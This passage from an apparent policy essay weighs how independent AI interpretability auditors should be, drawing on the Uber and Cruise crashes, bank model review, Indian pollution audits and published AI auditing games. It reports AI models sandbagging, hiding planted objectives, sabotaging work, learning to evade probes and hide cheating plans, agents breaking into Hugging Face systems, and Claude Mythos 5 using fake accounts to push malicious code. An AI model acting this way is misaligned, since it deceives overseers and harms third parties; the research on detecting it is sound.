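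According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. A separate technical assessment of whether the argument is right draws on expertise within the development team, whose members understand the system best. The company doesn't have to make the safety case public, and the assessment report states how far the company conforms to the standard without disclosing what the safety case contains.

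### Uber had nobody whose only job was safety

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its design ruled out emergency braking and relied on the human operator, who had been looking at a phone, to intervene.

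The Board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed several failures at Uber that contributed to the crash, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. The group employed over 1,000 people, but it had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations was supposed to assess that risk alongside his other duties.

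This mattered because operations had its own goals. In autumn 2017 the group cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which it called an operational decision that let it use more test vehicles. It had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. A separate safety manager might not have prevented either change, but would have been responsible for challenging both.

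Better access would not have helped much. Cameras in Uber's cars filmed the operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy. But managers seldom watched the videos, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible infraction. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched footage of this operator before the crash.

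Afterwards, Uber set up a safety department under a new head with a background in safety management. It moved operational safety and training out of operations and made them independent of the development and testing teams, which is roughly the management part of I3. Any employee could now report a concern and request that testing stop. We can't tell how much the new structure alone improved safety, because Uber changed the software at the same time. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

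### Cruise's safety staff found the problem and lost the argument

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had safety staff. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped for a moment, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators, and Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

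At 3:45 the next morning an engineer worked out from technical data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and posted this in a channel with 77 employees. Shortly after noon the engineering and safety teams presented a detailed analysis, then asked the senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until engineers had developed a quick fix. Vogt, the chief executive, reportedly called the accident an "edge case". He and West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data didn't justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record.

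That position had some basis, since this was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles of driving. But on 24 October the state suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, and within days Cruise paused driverless operations in all its markets. It then recalled 950 driving systems and told the federal regulator that a software update would have kept the car stationary. The safety and engineering teams had asked for something close to this on the first day.

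They also had little control over what outsiders heard. According to people Quinn Emanuel interviewed, Vogt insisted on approving any video or statement for the media. Hours after senior leaders had learned that the car had not stopped immediately after the impact, communications staff were still telling reporters that it had. In meetings with regulators, employees played a full video, or tried to over a bad internet connection, and waited for questions instead of explaining that the car had dragged the woman.

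Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, so its conclusion about intent deserves some caution. But it reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and criticized the executives harshly. It left Cruise's safety processes to engineering experts, so its report is good evidence of what happened to one finding, but not of how the safety team was set up.

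| Question | Uber, before the 2018 crash | Cruise, after the 2023 accident |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it reports to | Fail: the head of operations was also the safety manager | Unclear, though the safety staff reached the chief executive within a day |
| Money, computing power, pay | Fail: there was no safety division to fund | Unclear |
| What it may see | Pass, but managers seldom looked at the footage | Pass: the teams had the car's data within hours |
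| Who picks its questions | Fail: nobody had the sole job of asking | Pass: the teams raised the grounding of the fleet themselves |
| Who decides what it publishes | Unclear | Fail: executives and communications staff |
| Can its findings stop operations? | Fail: the head of operations would have had to halt operations | Fail: two executives declined to ground the fleet |

I3 would have forced Uber to change. It might have made no difference at Cruise, where an independent department could have produced the same analysis and Vogt could have given the same answer. The firm advised Cruise to have a chief safety officer or senior engineer, together with a regulatory lawyer, approve every accident report before it was filed. That would give safety staff more say over disclosure, but none of the firm's recommendations would let them ground the fleet.

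### Where an interpretability group would fit

If carmakers and driving companies such as Waymo, Tesla, Wayve, Nvidia and Toyota used interpretability, the independence these standards require would depend on the task, as it does under the three lines model. Tracing why a network mistakes a cyclist for a road sign, so that colleagues can retrain it, is development work. If the analysis goes into the safety case as evidence, someone else has to review it. Researchers who judge whether the safety case holds up for an ASIL D function need I3 independence.

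A company might therefore want two interpretability groups, or one group and an assessor who understands its methods. The second option is cheaper, but the assessor must be skilled enough to notice when a plausible explanation of an activation is wrong.

### What AI labs could borrow

AI labs could most easily borrow the practice of matching the checker's independence to the risk. A lab could let a colleague check a small model that sorts email, but require a separate department to check a model with dangerous cyber abilities. For interpretability teams, the I3 condition on resources would also need to cover computing power.

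AI labs could also copy the timing of carmakers' safety checks. ZVEI's guideline calls for compliance whenever there is a risk to people's health, including when a company tests early vehicles, though usually not for samples that stay in the laboratory. Uber's car was still a prototype when it killed someone, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were running a benchmark. A check just before release would have come too late in both cases.

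Grading the risk would be harder for an AI lab than for a carmaker. A brake has one job, so engineers can reasonably estimate how often it matters and whether a driver could recover if it failed. A general-purpose model may help with homework in one conversation and operate a company's servers in the next. The lab would probably have to grade it by the worst plausible use, and the training team would have an interest in a low grade. ISO 26262 partly addresses this conflict of interest, because the hazard analysis also gets a confirmation review.

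The bigger obstacle is that the car standards depend on a written description of what the software should do. ZVEI says the objective of software unit design is to implement units as specified. Verification should then show that each unit meets its requirements and contains no undesired functionality. An assessor can trace a braking requirement to the code that fulfils it. A lab can write down how it wants a language model to behave, but nobody can identify the weights that carry out each sentence of that description.

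Both car cases show a milder version of this problem. Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the Cruise accident, found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to it. Just before impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg. The system therefore mistook a frontal collision for a side collision and pulled over, as it was designed to do after a side collision. After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers had to change their software so that it could account for the possibility that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk was crossing the road. An independent assessor who only compared the software with its specification could have passed both systems, because the specifications had the same gaps as the software.

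Carmakers also keep the work manageable by dividing up their software. If they can show that the ordinary parts can't interfere with the safety-related parts, only the safety-related parts need the strictest treatment. Otherwise they develop everything to the highest ASIL that any part requires. A language model seems hard to divide this way because a single neuron may serve unrelated purposes, so the strictest grade would probably apply to the whole model.

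Interpretability could partly serve the purpose that a specification serves for a car, since it is one way to look for undesired functionality in a system that nobody designed part by part. An assessor can keep a distance from the people who developed a brake and still know what to check, because the requirements are written down, but at an AI lab much of what an assessor would need to know is unwritten knowledge held by the people who trained the model.

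## Does separation cut researchers off from what they need?

Researchers have no full specification of a model to check against, so those outside the training team have to rely on the model itself, its training records and the people who trained it. Researchers who move to another department, as Google's responsibility team did, can keep access to all three because their permissions can move with them, but those who work for a different organisation usually lack access to most of them.

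### What one investigation used

One investigation of Claude Opus 4.6 used a lab's access to early checkpoints, activations and training data. The early checkpoints sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their tool to the activations and found that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker before the word "vodka", the most plausible clue in the prompt. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples in the training data.

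An outsider with an ordinary account could have tried the champagne test, but couldn't have read the activations or confirmed the cause. They might never have seen the fault, because it appeared in early checkpoints.

| What a study uses | What researchers do with it | What they lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, alter and retrain the model, or copy it to build tools | Nearly all work on the internals |
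| Activations | Look for things the model represents but doesn't write | Signs of unspoken suspicion or intent |
| Checkpoints | Compare the model before and after a round of training | The point at which a behaviour appeared |
| Training data | Trace a behaviour to the examples that taught it | Often the cause, even when they can describe the fault |
| Computing power | Build tools for large models and run many tests | Work on the largest models |
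| Talks with engineers | Learn what went wrong and where to look | Time, and facts that nobody recorded |

Computing power limits even researchers inside an AI lab. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the paper's tool generates hundreds of tokens (words or parts of words) about each activation, so running it on an entire long transcript is impractical.

### The 2025 blind auditing game

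In 2025, Anthropic ran the closest thing to a controlled test of how much these materials help. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes this "auditing game", in which some researchers planted a fault in a model and others tried to find it without knowing what it was.

This fault concerned reward models, which score an AI model's answers during training as a stand-in for human judges. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the game, describe how it worked. The researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and, more harmfully, a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an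 auditor had to go beyond noticing odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate, and find the motive behind them, which was to do whatever the model believed a reward model would score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. This is plausible, because the documents in that data about the Oxford study practically state the answer.

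Four teams are too few to establish much. Even if every team had the same chance of winning, three wins out of four would be compatible with a true chance anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and the teams presumably didn't have the same chance. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that auditors vary in skill, that nobody can play again after learning the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for a statistically meaningful result is close to impossible. When a team with less access loses a game like this, nobody can tell whether it lost because of its access or its skill.

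### Did the training data matter more than the tools?

AI agents can replay the game any number of times because each one starts without knowing the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that a single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning.

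These two kinds of tool overlapped more than that result suggests. The interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which learns its features from a body of text. Agents could win when that text included the invented documents, but failed when it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect the autoencoder worked largely as a complicated way to search the training data. So with the tools of 2025, the data probably mattered more.

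The newer tool, which turns activations into English, changes this somewhat. The researchers trained it only on generic text. Anthropic reports that agents using it won between 12% and 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. An auditor that misses the motive in at least 85% of attempts is still a weak safeguard. The researchers had also extended the marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old scheme undervalued it. The change may well have been fair, but it favoured the tool they had built.

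The tool didn't make the auditors independent of the builder either, because they needed the model's weights to train it. They also had to choose which layer to read, and they chose one just before the middle because earlier research on the same model had found a relevant feature there. When they trained a version on a later layer, its output often mentioned individual preferences, such as the one for chocolate, but never reward models. An outsider who hadn't seen the earlier research might have had to train the tool several times, at considerable cost, before it found anything.

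Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages, and mostly looked there. An engineer who had worked on the model could easily have corrected that assumption.

### Later benchmarks favour simpler tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools on a much larger set of models. They made 56 models, mainly from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and the researchers trained it not to confess. An AI agent audited each model, usually with one extra tool, and could make ten guesses about the behaviour.

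With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% without touching the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied pieces of raw text for the faulty model to continue. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most thoroughly against confessing.

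If a prompting method beats the interpretability tools, an outside team may lose little by not having the model's activations, which weakens the argument that outsiders need white-box access. The team would still need more than a chat window, because the method bypasses the usual conversation format, and a lab would have to allow that.

The agents were partly to blame. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. A human interpretability researcher might have made better use of this clue. An odd behaviour narrowly trained into a model may also be easier to find than a fault that develops by itself.

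*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its planted bias and how often a black-box audit found it. If this holds more widely, black-box auditing works best on models that state their biases, which are the ones for which researchers least need interpretability. But nobody has shown that current interpretability tools work well on the other models. On the hardest models that Sheshadri and colleagues made, no tool of any kind beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme also found that agents with activation-reading tools were no better at predicting how a change to a prompt would affect a model than agents that only read the transcript.

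### Weights without time or history

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested people instead of agents, under conditions meant to resemble a real outside evaluation. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities by doing worse on a test than it could. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave three or four auditors the weights of five models, two of which were sandbagging.

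The auditors knew nothing about how the models had been trained. They weren't allowed to work out which original model each one came from, because they could then have compared the two models' scores. An in-house team could usually make that comparison using an earlier checkpoint.

After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model out of five correctly. They were confident that only a model called Cedar should be deployed, but Cedar was sandbagging. They had also tried probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. The probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust them.

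The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. Training a model on a single correct answer brought out the abilities it had been hiding, which is how they caught Cedar. In the end, they judged two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time for retraining tests that, according to a later analysis, would probably have corrected their verdicts on two more.

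So having the weights didn't help these auditors much. More time would probably have helped, and the original models would have helped even more. The game can't show how much better insiders would have done, because nobody gave the same models to an in-house team. Also, only one team of auditors played, and the test was harsh because the people who made the models were trying to fool them.

An in-house game at Anthropic went much better, but it was much easier. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, correctly classified all five within two hours. An AI agent had already run about 2,100 test conversations but flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its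 report. Bowman caught the other two by reading the most suspicious conversations. The audit didn't require interpretability, because some of the models openly wrote about their plans.

Familiarity with the company may have helped. The saboteurs misbehaved mostly on tasks that looked like Anthropic's internal work, and Treutlein and colleagues note that these models should be hard to tell from harmless ones without data of that kind. An outside evaluator who has never seen how Anthropic uses Claude internally would find it harder to write a convincing test, but might still manage, since the saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

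### Three levels of access

Outside evaluators rarely get a model's weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed three access levels so that labs and evaluators could at least describe the access they have agreed on. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
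| The model | Send inputs to the model, its checkpoints and versions without safety training; read its reasoning; switch filters off | Retrain it on the evaluator's own data; see how probable it considers each word | Read and change activations; retrain it towards any goal the evaluator sets |
| Information | Outline of the training data; brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports |
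| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Most interpretability work needs AL3, because the first two levels don't include activations. AL1 includes checkpoints, but the evaluator can only question them, not look inside. Even AL3 might not have been enough for the 2025 auditing game, in which agents searched the training data. A breakdown of a dataset might list synthetic documents without showing that some describe an imaginary Oxford study. Controlled searches of the data, which Charnock and colleagues list among the fullest forms of disclosure, would come closer to providing what the game required.

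In practice, evaluators got much less. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Labs had occasionally let outsiders retrain a model or see word probabilities. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with white-box access. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information from before January 2026, so they may have missed private arrangements, and they don't cover the outside researchers who worked inside labs later in 2026.

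Labs have reasons for limiting outside researchers' access besides avoiding embarrassment. Someone who can read activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, and an evaluator who works for several labs could carry knowledge from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements.

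Deeper access is also less useful when researchers have only a week. The auditors in the sandbagging game had the weights and still ran out of time. An interpretability team that received activations on Monday and had to report on Friday might do little more than run tools it had already built.

### How much the work relies on colleagues

None of the three levels includes conversations with the people who trained the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lab appoint a liaison. This would help, but the liaison would also decide who could speak to whom.

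An older study, *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), describes what those conversations used to contribute. It draws on interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies about models for tasks such as scoring loans and predicting deaths in hospital. It divides the people involved into builders, who design and test a model; breakers, who look for problems in it; and consumers, who use its results. Breakers included doctors, business analysts, product managers and legal auditors, and one person could have more than one role.

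Builders depended on breakers from the beginning. Before building a model, they asked business analysts which variables made sense for predicting loan repayment. During testing, domain experts helped them choose cases where the model should behave in a certain way. After launch, it was often hard to tell who was responsible for a problem. One practitioner had asked a data scientist to check a model's settings and was told to reuse the previous ones. When something went wrong, the practitioner couldn't tell whether the fault was in the model or in the software around it, and then had to find the right person to fix it. An outsider with only the documentation probably wouldn't learn of such a conversation.

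The same closeness can weaken a check. An engineer at a bank told Hong and colleagues that involving the compliance team in the design made it easier to gain that team's trust later, when the model needed approval. But the compliance team then judges a model it helped to design.

The interviews are weak evidence about today's labs. Hong and colleagues found their interviewees through acquaintances and referrals, and most of the models were far simpler than a chatbot. A doctor can judge whether a patient's age should affect a prediction, but not whether a language model's activations look right. Researchers who study language models may therefore rely less on experts in other fields and more on the engineers who trained the models.

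### Open weights and remote access

Critics could reply that outsiders don't need to join a lab, because they can study open-weight models or examine closed ones remotely.

Open weights have made much of this research possible. Sheshadri and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both built faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B and released them, so anyone with the hardware can repeat the audits. Anthropic has published the code for its activation-reading tool and trained versions for several open models. Outside groups can therefore check whether a lab's tool works as well as the lab says.

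But the tool may not work equally well on the lab's own model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that helped with models trained one way did harm with models trained another way, even though the models had the same origin. Work on Llama could not have uncovered the mistranslated examples in the training data for Opus 4.6.

Remote access is a better answer to this objection. The lab keeps the weights on its own servers, and evaluators run their analyses through an interface that returns the results. A probe would suit this arrangement because it is small and needs only activations. The tool that turns activations into English would be harder to support, since evaluators would have to train it on the lab's machines, and the lab would probably have to supply the computing power. Engineers could answer questions by video call if the lab gave them the time.

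The technology for remote access isn't quite ready, either. Charnock and colleagues write that secure enclaves, protected environments that let two parties compute something without revealing their secrets to each other, still require everyone to be online at once. Such privacy-preserving tools also need to handle large computations more efficiently before labs can rely on them at scale. Remote access could plausibly replace working at the lab for many studies, but it is still mostly a proposal.

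It would also leave the lab in charge of the connection. Charnock and colleagues recommend audit trails that record who connected, which files they opened and what operations they ran. These are sensible security, but a lab that read them could learn what its evaluators suspected before they reported anything.

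## Does working for the builder bias what researchers find?

Researchers inside a lab have more access to its models than outsiders do, but an unfavorable finding could also do them more harm. Even if everyone is honest, this can bias what they choose to study, how they interpret the evidence, and what gets published.

Suppose an interpretability team spends half a year studying why a model invents citations, because customers complain about it, and never checks whether the model hides its abilities in tests. Every paper the team writes may be sound, but readers will still think too well of the model, and they can't correct for this because nobody publishes a list of the studies a team didn't do. A lab also influences what outsiders study. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the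 British government's testers, which it had never done before.

Biased conclusions are easier to catch if the reasoning is public. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would make it riskier. Redwood Research singled out one step in the argument, that Anthropic's assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model. People who want to release a model will accept that step more easily than people who don't, but outsiders could question it because Anthropic had published it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is even easier to question. It divides the case into separate claims, rates some "very unlikely" and others only "somewhat unlikely" to be wrong in the dangerous direction, and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

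Labs redact parts of their risk reports before publishing them. Anthropic let its internal Stress-Testing Team read the text redacted from a report on Mythos Preview, planned to show it to some external reviewers, and asked both groups whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a decent check on redactions, but it can't uncover findings that nobody wrote down.

### Pay and shares

Many lab researchers hold shares in their employer. Suppose a researcher with $2 million in shares finds a fault in a model. If reporting it delays the release and the shares fall 3%, the researcher loses $60,000. If the researcher keeps quiet and the fault later causes a public disaster, the shares might fall 20%, a loss of $400,000.

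Whether silence pays then depends on how likely the fault is to come out. At a 50% chance, silence costs $200,000 on average, so a selfish shareholder would report the fault. At 5%, it costs only $20,000, so the same shareholder would say nothing. Shares therefore give researchers a reason to report faults that would surface anyway and to overlook those that would probably stay hidden. This is unfortunate for interpretability, since its main appeal is that it might find those hidden faults.

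Few people calculate how their findings might affect the value of their shares, and many safety researchers took the job because they worry about AI. Salary and promotion probably matter more from day to day, because a manager decides them and researchers know what the manager hopes to hear. There seems to be no published study of whether shares or bonuses change what lab researchers report, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

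Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a study of a credit rating agency that had two teams judge the same complex securities. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Being further from the business side seems to have improved accuracy even though both teams had the same employer.

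### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues also ran the best experiment on this question. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. To prevent abuse, the state barred audit firms from serving a plant for more than three years in a row. Audit teams also needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. Yet many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

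The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues, working with the state regulator, chose half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- The regulator's scheme assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor got a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
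- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how well the readings matched the backchecks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they presumably attracted less attention than a much lower reading would have. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

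Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports under the two systems and found that the same auditors reported more truthfully when the plant didn't choose and pay them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

This is strong evidence that who pays can affect what an expert reports, but the 80% figure doesn't apply to AI labs. Some of the auditors were apparently making up numbers, and there is no sign that lab researchers do that. Pollution is also easier to check, because a second person can repeat a reading a week later, while two honest researchers can disagree about what the same activation means.

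Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so their experiment can't show which of them caused the effect. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. A lab that only arranged for a foundation to pay its interpretability team would be copying part of one change. Backchecks may be easier to adopt. A lab could give a second team the same access and have it redo a random fifth of the first team's analyses, without telling the first team which ones.

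### JPMorgan had a separate review group

Banks have long employed people to check the models their colleagues build. JPMorgan had such a group in 2012, when its Chief Investment Office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives in the "London Whale" trades.

The office measured its risk partly by value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day under normal conditions. In January 2012 the portfolio was over its limit. The office had a new model ready that gave a much lower figure. JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the office, approved the model at the end of the month, and the reported risk fell by about half.

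JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the reviewers had noticed staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand, and had called this error-prone. They approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the office would automate the process, and nobody checked whether it had. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the office had made the reviewers hurry, and thought it might also have made them more willing to overlook the flaws. Nobody noticed at the time that one formula divided a change by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the result half as large as it should have been.

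The review group was independent on the organisation chart, since the traders weren't in charge of it. Its members saw the flaw, but they lacked the time or the will to delay a model that an important office wanted quickly. An interpretability team could easily end up in the same position a week before a launch, if it found a worrying activation with a plausible innocent explanation and someone promised to look into it later.

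In April 2011, nine months before the approval, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance telling banks to have people with no stake in the result validate their models. The regulators recognised that reviewers also needed competence, influence and suitable pay.

The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text still covers validation, and a summary of the FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "effective independent challenge" among its main points. But the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents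 on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. In April the regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use such systems. For now, an AI lab that wants to copy the banks' rules on independent review would be copying guidance that is weaker than before and doesn't cover language models.

### A detector can't be both a training tool and a test

Money and deadlines affect auditors in many trades. But even if interpretability researchers are entirely honest, the more they help the training team, the less useful their tools are for checking the trained model.

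Suppose a lab has 100 candidate versions of a model, and 10 of them are deceptive. The lab has a probe that catches 9 of the 10 and never raises a false alarm. It discards those 9, then runs the probe on the remaining 91 and gets no alarms. One of the 91 is still deceptive, and the lab kept it because the probe can't detect it.

| | Deceptive models | Chance that a model picked at random is deceptive | Deceptive models the probe can catch |
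|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 10 of 100 | 10% | 9 |
| After screening | 1 of 91 | 1.1% | 0 |

The screening was worth doing, since it cut the risk from 10% to about 1%. But the second round of results adds no evidence, because the probe would have flagged nothing whether or not the lab still had a deceptive model. If the lab uses the probe to pick a model and then publishes the probe's clean result as evidence that the model is safe, it counts the same evidence twice.

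Now suppose the interpretability team has kept back a second probe that the training team has never used. This probe also raises no false alarms, and it has a 90% chance of catching a deceptive model that the first probe missed. If it doesn't flag the model the lab wants to release, the chance that this model is deceptive drops from 1 in 91 to about 1 in 900.

That holds only if the two probes miss different things. If the team trained both on the same examples, the second might catch only 20% of what the first missed. If the second probe then flagged nothing, the chance would fall only from 1 in 91 to about 1 in 114. The second probe also stops being a test if the training team is allowed to keep resubmitting new versions until the probe flags nothing.

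Choosing between finished models is the milder case. A lab can also build the probe's score into the reward, so that training changes the model until the probe stops flagging it. The model might become honest, or it might become deceptive in a way the probe can't detect. If 6 of the 9 detected models become honest and 3 learn to evade the probe, the lab has 4 deceptive models out of 100, none of which the probe flags. Discarding the 9 would have left only 1 deceptive model.

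Throughout 2025 and 2026, researchers argued about whether developers should train models on what a monitoring method finds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued against it in a March 2025 essay, *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He said that the model learns to defeat the method, and developers can no longer see what it is doing. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had just published an example in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). They penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped writing the plan down.

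That experiment involved written reasoning, and activations might be harder to disguise. Cundy and Gleave tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), where they used a detector that reads activations to help decide which answers to reward during training. Under some conditions, the model learned to evade the detector and was deceptive more than 85% of the time. It learned to be honest when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when training kept the model close to its original version.

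Nanda took the other side in February 2026, in a post called *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*. Nanda didn't know whether labs should ever train their strongest models this way, but thought it might help safety a great deal and that refusing to study it would be a mistake. Such a method could help because ordinary training rewards answers that look right to a judge, and so can teach a model to fool the judge. A signal from inside the model might distinguish an honest mistake from a lie. That month Goodfire published *Features as Rewards*, in which researchers trained an open Google model, Gemma 3 12B, with rewards from probes that detect invented facts. The model became 58% less likely to make things up. The result is useful, even though Goodfire has an interest in the method's success.

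Both sides accept that training on a detector makes it less useful as a test. They disagree mainly about whether a lab can keep enough other detectors out of training, and whether a model that learns to evade one detector will also evade the rest. Nobody has settled either question for the largest models, so a lab that trains on one probe should probably assume that similar probes have also become less reliable.

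A detector can also influence training without anyone adding it to the reward. If researchers tell the training team every week which behaviours the probe flagged, and the team adjusts the training data until the flags disappear, the effect is similar, though slower. Anthropic's April update has a section on the risks of "contamination" and "Goodharting". "Goodharting" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, has a section on training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure.

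Somebody therefore has to keep a few detectors secret from the training team, which is hard for people who work with that team every day. It is hardest where one team both trains and tests the model, as Anthropic's Alignment team does. An outside group could keep a detector secret more easily, if the lab gave it enough access to build one.

### Two accounts of one incident

Comparing what insiders and outsiders conclude from the same evidence would help answer this question. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and targeted real people. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The attempt failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm. On 23 October, Anthropic, which built the model, published *An alignment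 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and AISI, which tested it, published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

The two largely agree about what happened. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models did far less of this. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which suggests that employment doesn't always make researchers describe bad behaviour mildly.

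Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation, adding increasing evidence that the target was a real person. The model often went ahead even when it would say, if they stopped and asked, that doing so would harm a real person. Its reasons for treating the person as part of the exercise were frequently bad, and the clearly bad ones all supported carrying on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and note that Anthropic had found a similar bias in other incidents it analysed.

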